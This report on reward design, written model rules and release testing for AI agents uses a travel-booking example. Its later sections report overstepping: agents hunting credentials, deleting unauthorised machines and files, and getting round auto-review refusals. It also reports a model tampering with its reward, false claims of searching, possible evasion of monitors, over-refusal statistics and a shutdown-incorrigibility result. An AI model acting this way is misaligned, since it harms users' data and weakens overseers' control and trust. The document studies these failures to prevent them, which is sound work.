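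*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the closest relative of attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions when the agent is choosing between them and involves no training. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Five copies of a weaker model, each assigned one ethical dimension such as honesty or harm, scored every available action from 0 to 10. The penalty for an action was the sum of the differences between its five scores and those of a baseline action. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations.

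Their method also adjusts the weight during play. After each step, it adds 0.1 × (avoidable violations − target rate) to w. With a target of 10%, one violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each, the results were:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
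| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target removed two fifths of the violations without reducing reward, while the strictest reduced reward by more than a quarter. This is a workable answer to the tuning problem, but it requires a monitor that reports violations after every step. The monitor here was a language model with a list of 13 kinds of misconduct, so the experiment doesn't test whether the penalty catches harms that nobody listed. Overman and Bayati add that the method controls a long-run average and is less suited to rare catastrophes.

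The same limit applies to an experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), which tested a penalty for favours that broke an absent team's software. Among GPT-6-Luna agents, the penalty reduced the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of tasks in which agents did favours, harmful or not, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

Measures of what people can do have also been applied to language models, as a quantity to increase instead of a basis for penalties. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only text that a language model can easily predict from what the person has written so far. The assistant stops when the text becomes hard to predict, on the theory that the person has a real choice to make at that point. A travel agent built on this principle would fill in the passenger's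 name and booking number and leave the choice of hotel room to the user.

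## Written rules and asking before acting

Every impact penalty needs a weight, so the developer has to decide how heavily to penalize change. They can avoid most of these decisions by describing good conduct in a document and rewarding the agent for following it. A rule such as "get permission before cancelling anything the user didn't mention" protects the colleague's room without anyone having to decide how much the room matters. Marklund and colleagues would call such a reward deontological, because it depends on actions instead of outcomes.

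### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and it gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule, but users and developers can change many of the rules below that level. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) set three root rules for actions that go beyond a request:

- No other objectives: the model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. OpenAI specifically rules out seeking revenue for the company, evading shutdown, accumulating resources and acting as an enforcer of law or morality.
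- Scope of autonomy: the model and the user need a shared understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. The model may not go outside that scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest.
- Side effects: the model should minimise them, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps that it can easily undo.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model lists the flights, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections. OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a record with fields for allowed tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that a program can enforce it. This record is close to an authorisation set that the user helped write.

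OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new text with the August version, reports that the model now needs "explicit and specific" permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. The side-effects rule moved from root level to user level, so a user or developer can now explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the demotion, though he reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it made no practical difference. One part stayed at root level, which requires the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Without that requirement, an agent could learn to be careless in simulators,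 and its developers couldn't trust what they measured there.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, it sets a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise prefers good values to strict rules. Its reason is that a model trained on a narrow rule may learn something broader and worse. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, may come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person.

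The constitution's main guide for side effects is the conduct of an exemplary professional, who stays within what they have been asked and authorised to do and is honest about what they did and didn't do. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer to a question, for example by making reversible choices. According to Anthropic, the moment before a destructive action is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

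Anthropic has no close equivalent of "no other objectives", because it wants Claude to have ethical values of its own. But it limits how Claude may act on those values. Claude should not seek unauthorised power or undermine human oversight, and for now it should basically rule out whistleblowing without authorisation.

Both documents rule out the travel agent's overreach, but they might differ over the airport car, which the user would almost certainly want on Saturday. OpenAI's 2025 wording requires the agent to ask unless the car falls within the agreed scope. Claude has more room to infer what the user's request covers.

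### How the documents enter training

Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude uses the text to write training documents and conversations, produce replies that fit the constitution, and rank possible replies. Those rankings can serve as preference labels, like the outputs of the judge model described in the first section.

OpenAI says less about its methods. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and adds that different kinds of behaviour often need different techniques. It names deliberative alignment as one, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) described in *Deliberative Alignment*. A model first writes answers while reasoning about the relevant safety rules, which are included in its context. A judge model with access to the rules filters these answers, and training then teaches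 the model to produce similar reasoning without seeing the rules. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the rules, and its score becomes part of the reward.

Models don't always follow their written rules. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 per cent range. Training can lag behind revisions to the rules, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

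### From a rule to a number

A grader works best with questions that have definite answers. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI's rules on refusals into small propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" and "the reply judges the user". A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true of a reply. The reward was a weighted sum of these estimates plus the score from an ordinary reward model. A model trained on this reward scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with answering harmless requests, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback.

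For the travel agent, a developer might write three propositions: the agent did what the user asked, it had permission for every other change, and it didn't report any change it hadn't made. In the first two columns of scores, the agent earns one point for each true proposition. In the last column, it gets −1 if the second or third proposition is false. Otherwise, it gets 1 for doing the task and 0 for not doing it.

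| Behaviour | Points, grader sees messages only | Points, grader also sees the tool log | Breaches first, with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Overreaching | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| False | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Passive | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A grader that reads only the messages gives full marks to both harmful agents. If it also reads the log, both score below the careful agent, but adding up points still lets the overreaching agent tie with the passive one, because its completed task makes up for the cancelled room. Adding points gives every rule equal weight and lets following one offset breaking another. Comparing breaches first avoids this, because no amount of good work can then make up for a breach.

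Even with a log, a grader can misjudge what the user permitted. If the agent asked "shall I tidy up the rest of the trip?" and the user said yes, the grader may accept this as permission to cancel a room the user never thought of. "No other objectives" is even harder to grade, because it concerns what the model is pursuing. A travel agent could recommend a more expensive fare in the same words whether it was giving good advice or trying to raise revenue.

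Vague terms in written rules leave graders to decide which actions are "proportionate" and which harms go beyond social norms. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to 12 models. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 of them. When three language models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's Spec, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward based on any one of those judges would partly teach the agent that judge's interpretation of the Spec.

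Worked examples can narrow the range of ways to read a rule if they come from near its boundary. OpenAI's new text includes a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks for a lava cake. The assistant violates the rule if it places the order immediately or flatly refuses, and complies if it asks whether this is a deliberate exception. But Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Such examples wouldn't help a grader much either.

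Rules can also conflict, and authority levels settle many of these conflicts if the grader knows the levels. Suppose the travel company, as developer, instructs the agent not to ask follow-up questions. This instruction outranks a user-level rule about side effects, but it doesn't explicitly permit the agent to cancel rooms, so the agent should move the flight and leave the room alone. Under the 2025 OpenAI text, a model should default to inaction when two root rules conflict. This is reasonable before a task begins, but if the agent stops halfway through a rebooking, after giving up the old seat and before buying the new one, the traveller has no flight.

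### Why an uncertain agent has reason to ask

Rules that require questions have a theory behind them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over it and learns from what the person does. Since the robot earns the person's true reward, information about θ is valuable to it.

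*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) applies this to a single decision. The robot can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person block it. Let U be the action's value to the person, which the robot doesn't know. Acting is worth E[U] and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person blocks exactly the actions with negative value, proposing is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. The advantage disappears when the robot is certain whether U is positive or negative, and it shrinks when the person makes mistakes.

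*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains why an agent should be uncertain even after someone has given it a reward function. A designer chooses a reward that works in the situations they have in mind, so the agent should treat the choice as evidence about those situations. In the paper's model, the probability that the designer picks a particular reward is proportional to

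exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the designer's test environment)

where a higher β means a more reliable designer.

Suppose a travel company's designer chose a reward for the flight alone over one that also protects hotel rooms, and the agent at first thinks it equally likely that rooms matter or don't. If no test trip included a room, both rewards would have worked equally well, so the choice gives the agent no evidence about rooms and it should stay at 50%. But if the test trips did include rooms, and the flight-only reward led to cancellations that made the outcome worth 0 if rooms matter and 1 if they don't, then with β = 3 the agent would be about 91% sure that rooms don't matter.

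Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then had the agent choose cautiously among the reward functions it still considered plausible. In their grid world, the designer's map had grass and dirt but no lava. The agent later encountered lava and went around it, although its reward did not cover lava. A conversational agent can do better by asking about unfamiliar things instead of just avoiding them. The delayed-specification games described earlier did not include that option.

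The main objection is that the designer has to specify the uncertainty correctly, which may be as hard as specifying the reward. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which an error in the space of possible rewards removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The travel agent can fail in the same way. If every possibility it considers assumes that a hotel room serves only the person who booked it, it will wrongly conclude that a traveller arriving on Saturday doesn't need Friday's room, and it will be too confident to ask. Even with a correct set of possibilities, an agent stops deferring once it is confident that it has learned enough.

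OpenAI's October 2026 text partly avoids this problem with a new root rule on oversight. According to 日本時事新聞, the rule states that the model's judgement can be wrong even when it is confident, and requires it to cooperate when authorised people correct or stop it. The duty therefore doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. However, the rule covers human control, and wouldn't require a confident travel agent to ask about a room.

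The theory also describes an agent that plans with explicit probabilities, whereas a chat model trained on scores will ask only if asking has raised its score. The training tasks therefore have to reward asking. A developer could have many simulated users make the same request, with nothing in the opening message to show which of them want the room kept and which don't. Their hidden wishes then serve as θ.

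### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent is considering an extra action, such as cancelling the room. Let p be the chance that the user wants it, g the gain if they do, L the loss if they don't, and c the cost of a question in time and annoyance. If users always answer correctly, the agent's options are worth:

- Acting: pg − (1 − p)L
- Asking: pg − c
- Leaving it alone: 0

With p = 0.9, g = 1, L = 20 and c = 0.2, acting is worth −1.1 and asking is worth 0.7, so the agent should ask even though it has a 90% chance of being right. Acting and asking are worth the same when (1 − p)L = c, which here means p = 0.99. This threshold doesn't depend on g, so a larger gain doesn't make it more acceptable to act without asking.

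The answer changes a great deal with L. The table keeps g at 1 and c at 0.2.

| Extra action | L | Leave it alone | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the hotel room | 20 | p below 0.2 | p from 0.2 to 0.99 | p above 0.99 |
| Move the airport car, which the agent can move back | 0.5 | p below 0.2 | p from 0.2 to 0.6 | p above 0.6 |
| Add a note to the booking | 0.1 | p below 0.09 | Never | p above 0.09 |

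This is why a rule like "ask before anything irreversible" doesn't need exact values. Irreversible actions usually have a large L, so the agent should ask first for almost any value of p.

The rule also protects against poor estimates. If the agent puts p at 0.995 when the true figure is 0.9, it calculates that acting is worth 0.895 and asking 0.795, so it acts and loses 1.1 on average. To notice the error, a developer would have to look at the cases where the model is highly confident and tell whether it is right 99.5% or 90% of the time. On SABENCH's ambiguous tasks, models often wrote before asking despite an instruction to ask, which suggests that they need to be pushed toward asking.

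### Asking too often, and approving without reading

A grader that checks only for breaches will never penalize a refusal or a needless question. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) completely refused 38% of them. Agents can also ask too many questions. The *CollabLLM* model, trained to ask more when a request was ambiguous, also answered fewer clear questions directly. In their documents, OpenAI therefore tells its model to avoid unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions, and Anthropic treats excessive caution as a real drawback. A reward based on either document needs to account for those passages and subtract c for each needless question.

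Too many questions also make the answers worse. Suppose that users catch an unwanted action only a fraction q of the time when the agent asks, and approve it otherwise. Asking is then worth

pg − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c

For the hotel room with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this comes to −0.3. Asking is still better than acting, but leaving the room alone is better than either. Asking is best only when users catch more than 65% of unwanted cancellations.

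Evidence from older software suggests that q can be low. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions on the screen when installing Android apps. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure is harder to interpret, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

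*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching and intervening. This works for code that a person can inspect and revert, but not for a cancelled hotel booking if the room goes to another guest within minutes.

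OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to confirm everything. A reward limited to one conversation leaves out most of this harm, because a needless question on Monday lowers q for an important one on Thursday. Agreeing on a scope at the start replaces many small approvals with one. The wording of a question also matters. Users can see what is at stake in "Should the Friday room stay booked?", but they may click a button marked "approve all changes" without thinking.

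Some checks don't require asking the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents for which users set custom rules, with a separate check before an agent acts. Such a check can stop a cancellation that breaks the user's rules, even if the user has approved many earlier prompts without much thought. But it provides no information about the colleague, so when the rules don't mention hotel rooms, somebody still has to ask.

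## Testing the reward before and after release

Training may teach the agent something the developer did not intend, whatever mixture of ratings, record checks, penalties and rules the reward uses. Some faults can be found by reviewing the reward's design before training, some appear only after training, and some appear only when real users make requests that nobody imagined. The table lists seven checks in the order a developer can run them.

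| Step | For the travel agent | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the people and systems the agent can reach | The user, companions, hotel guests; flight, room and car records; saved payment cards | A tool can change a record that no check reads |
| 2. Write contrasting behaviours and score them | Careful, overreaching, false and passive | A harmful behaviour scores as high as the careful or passive one |
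| 3. Train, then compare the reward with an outcome it never used | Whether everyone affected had a seat and a bed | The reward rises while the outcome stays flat or gets worse |
| 4. Test side effects that were absent from training | Dinner reservations, adjacent seats | The agent protects hotel rooms but cancels dinners |
| 5. Measure over-caution | Clear requests that need no question | Harmful changes fall, but so do finished tasks |
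| 6. Replay realistic traffic | Last month's conversations, with the new agent replying | A harmful action is more common than in the current version |
| 7. Watch incidents and feed them back | Complaints from users and hotels | The same mistake returns in the next version |

### From paper to a trained agent

The list in step 1 should include everything the agent could gain access to, not just what its tools are meant to access. OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 describes a user who asked the Sol model to keep a data-processing job running. The job couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. A travel-booking agent that can read the user's inbox can probably reset the password of any account registered to that email address.

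Step 2 needs no training. The end-of-chat rating and the goal-only check both fail it. The authorisation penalty passes if the penalty for an unauthorised write is larger than the reward for reaching the goal and the developer also penalises false claims. If a learned model supplies any of the reward, the developer should word each behaviour in many ways, since the model may rank one version correctly and another wrongly.

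The outcome used in step 3 must be able to disagree with the reward, and a hidden check of the same kind as the reward may add little. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files, and looked for cheating with hidden tests, a judge model and a detector of edited files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

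Tests for step 4 should include situations with and without an obvious grader. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model trained on 80 environments that its developers knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, but it behaved well where there was no clear grader. A developer who tested it only without a clear grader would have missed this misbehaviour.

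Step 5 needs a definition of a needless question. OpenAI's July card has a usable definition, which is a request for permission when the agent could already act and no policy or ambiguity requires it to ask. The developer can count these questions on clear requests and also measure the share of tasks the agent finishes.

### Replaying real conversations

Step 6 tests the agent on requests that nobody wrote as a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method:

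1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and use its rate in these replies as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

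The simulation was used to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 releases. In 13 cases, the real rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed.

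OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real product.

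Those differences are hardest to remove when the agent uses tools. If the replayed travel agent could cancel real rooms, the test would cause the harm it was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tool results. This simulator gets the original conversation, the files as they stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services, so that its results are realistic. A judge model then compares a real run with a simulated one and tries to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them. Guessing would give 50%.

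Replays are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all traditional tests.

A new travel company has no earlier conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That is good enough for a rough forecast of what the agent will say, but old chats without tools can't show what it will do to bookings.

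### What the replay found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on coding work by its own employees. It replayed the last turn with both GPT-5.5 and Sol, and a monitoring model graded each result from 0 to 4. OpenAI published the findings before Sol's general release, in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* of 26 June 2026, and repeated them in the full card of 9 July.

Severity 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably be surprised by and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without asking, switching off monitoring systems and uploading private data to unapproved services. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI saw none.

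Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use. The highest rate in OpenAI's chart is 0.00251, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as a proportion of real coding tasks, or about one in 400. However, the monitor graded only one turn of each task, and an agent has more chances to go wrong in a job with many turns.

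OpenAI calls the absolute rates low. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, disagrees because users would strongly object to each case. He also questions OpenAI's advice to supervise the agent during long jobs, since people increasingly use such agents to avoid having to supervise the work.

In one case from employees' real use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected. A check that counted deleted machines would have rewarded this, but an authorisation set naming the three machines would have flagged it.

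The problem was less apparent in narrower tests. On a test of whether models ask for confirmation, Sol scored 0.93 in the general category and GPT-5.5 scored 0.94. When OpenAI replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Sol made about 30% fewer false claims of finished work than its predecessor. A travel company should therefore replay conversations in which its agent uses booking tools, because a good result on plain chat may not carry over to them.

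OpenAI suspects that part of the rise came from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. Instructions that stressed persistence could make it worse. A developer can test for this by replaying the same requests with and without the prompt's instruction to keep trying.

### The home-directory deletions

Soon after GPT-5.6 was released, the investor Matt Shumer said it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his entire production database, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Willison (2026) reproduces his explanation.

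The deletions most often happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer. This meant Codex was running without a sandbox to confine it to part of the machine, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands. On most systems, the variable $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point this variable at a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

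This explains a wiped Mac better than a lost production database, which would not normally be stored in someone's personal folder. Sottiaux said only that these were the most common circumstances, so there may have been other causes.

The June and July cards had warned that the model could delete important data, but they had not described this error. A replay might well miss it, because OpenAI's monitor judges misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and an agent that believes it is clearing a temporary folder has no misaligned reasoning to write down. Comparing the files before and after the run would reveal the loss regardless of what the agent believed.

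OpenAI first changed the product. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, it began updating its documentation, steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards, and it promised a post-mortem. The model in Codex stayed the same for at least some weeks, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update card states that Codex kept the July version when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 for ChatGPT on 6 August. OpenAI changed the training with the next generation, GPT-6 Astra, using worked examples of common sense in agentic settings and penalising cheating and unauthorised actions across many training tasks. It doesn't say which of these training changes, if any, responded to the deletions.

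### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 card compares Astra with Sol on several new tests, the first three at maximum reasoning effort:

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted shortcut during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
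| Received a flag of severity 3 or above in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have learned those particular tests. The last row is based on 54,218 tasks, with 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. If both models were equally prone to such behaviour, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

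Sol's 0.135% here covers all categories of misbehaviour, yet it is lower than the single bar of 0.251% in Sol's own card. The two figures come from different samples of tasks, and OpenAI revised its categories in between. A developer should therefore compare versions on the same tasks with the same grader, as OpenAI did within each card, rather than compare figures across cards.

Astra still overreached. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Flags for searching for credentials were more common than with Sol, although the total number of flags fell. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra targeted systems on the internet in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The drop is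 evidence that writing limits down helps, but the 2 remaining cases show that an agent can still break a limit it has read.

Low rates of misbehaviour are harder to interpret when the agent suspects a test. Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the tasks where either model voiced suspicion and still found 57% fewer severity-3 flags for Astra than for Sol, but this can't rule out unvoiced suspicion. The evaluator METR (2026) had warned in its review of Sol that a large drop in misbehaviour could be a reason for more concern, because later models might have learned to evade detection. Astra's written reasoning is also less revealing than Sol's. This favours grading a travel agent from booking records rather than from its reasoning.

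OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company as well. Inside the company, it introduced alignment tests that could block a model's use, and it restricted Astra before letting employees use it widely as a coding agent. It paused work with Astra that didn't meet the new safeguards until that work complied. OpenAI had seen overreach increase with Sol and released that model with advice to supervise it. Developers have less room to explain away a bad result if they decide before testing which results will stop a release.

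### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose the travel agent cancels no unrequested rooms in n independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the tests can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ruling out a rate of 0.003% takes about 100,000 tests without a failure. The table also applies each rate to a service with 10,000 requests a day, or 3.65 million a year.

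| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 36,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,650 |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 110 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.4 |

If Astra's 0.063% rate held for a coding service of that size, the service would see about 2,300 severity-3 actions a year. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks don't directly measure risk elsewhere.

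The formula assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Running the same 100 requests a thousand times each also doesn't count as 100,000 tests, because the agent may fail on other requests.

Finding unknown kinds of failure takes more data. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at a rate of at least 0.00286%, which would produce about 20 cases. They assumed they would notice any kind that appeared at least 10 times in their audit. When 20 cases are expected, the chance of getting fewer than 10 is about 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten new kinds raises the chance of missing one to 5%. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of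 appearing in a sample of one million.

Targeted tests can reduce the number of requests the developer has to run. Suppose the agent cancels rooms only when the trip includes a second traveller, which is the case in 1% of requests. A random sample of 100,000 requests then contains about 1,000 that could reveal the failure. The developer could run just those 1,000 and, if none failed, rule out a failure rate of 0.3% among requests with a second traveller, which is 0.003% of all requests. This works only if the developer has guessed correctly where the failures are. Replays and incidents can suggest where to look.

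### What incident reports can show

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labels the reports, and each can have several labels. The most common labels are overeagerness (43.4%), other misalignment (43.1%) and destructive actions (17.2%). Most reports describe negligible or minor harm, but the model rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical.

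The collection presents these as unverified reports. A detailed report can still reveal a kind of failure that no tester had thought of, and a developer who reproduces the failure no longer has to rely on the report's accuracy. Similar reports from many unconnected users also make it less likely that one person's faulty setup is the cause.

The reports can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. The 17.2% is a share of complaints, not of tasks. If one product draws 100 complaints from 10 million sessions and another draws 40 from 1 million, the second has four times the complaint rate. Even this comparison assumes that users of both products notice and report problems equally often. People are also more likely to post about a wiped computer than about a stray comment. A rise in reports over time may only mean that more people use agents.

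News coverage can also make one event look like many. On 12 July, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) said the deletions had affected users globally. Four days later, OpenAI said it had received a handful of reports. Neither account gives the number of sessions affected.

Smaller, curated lists are more reliable but leave more out. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. If OpenAI is right that the home-directory deletions were honest mistakes, they wouldn't qualify for the list, even though users lost their files.

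A developer can estimate how often problems occur from its own logs, because they record the total number of sessions. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in about five months and raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most about one per 20,000 sessions. This figure is inflated by the many alerts that came from staff deliberately provoking the agent, but it also leaves out anything the monitor missed.

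Live results can also be better than a test suggested. OpenAI's August update scored worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm, 0.901 compared with 0.967, but the company saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users. It said it would investigate the difference. Either the simulated users were unrealistic or the live measurement missed something, and a developer needs both results to find out which.

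When an incident occurs, the developer should reproduce it, add it to the contrasting behaviours from step 2 and check whether the reward ranks it correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the reward needs changing. If it is right, training probably contained too few situations of that kind. The developer should keep some variants of the incident, with different tools and different things to lose, out of training and use them to test the next version. The developer also needs a way to find out about incidents. A colleague who arrives on Friday to find no room will complain to the hotel, so the travel company should ask hotels which of its cancellations guests have disputed.
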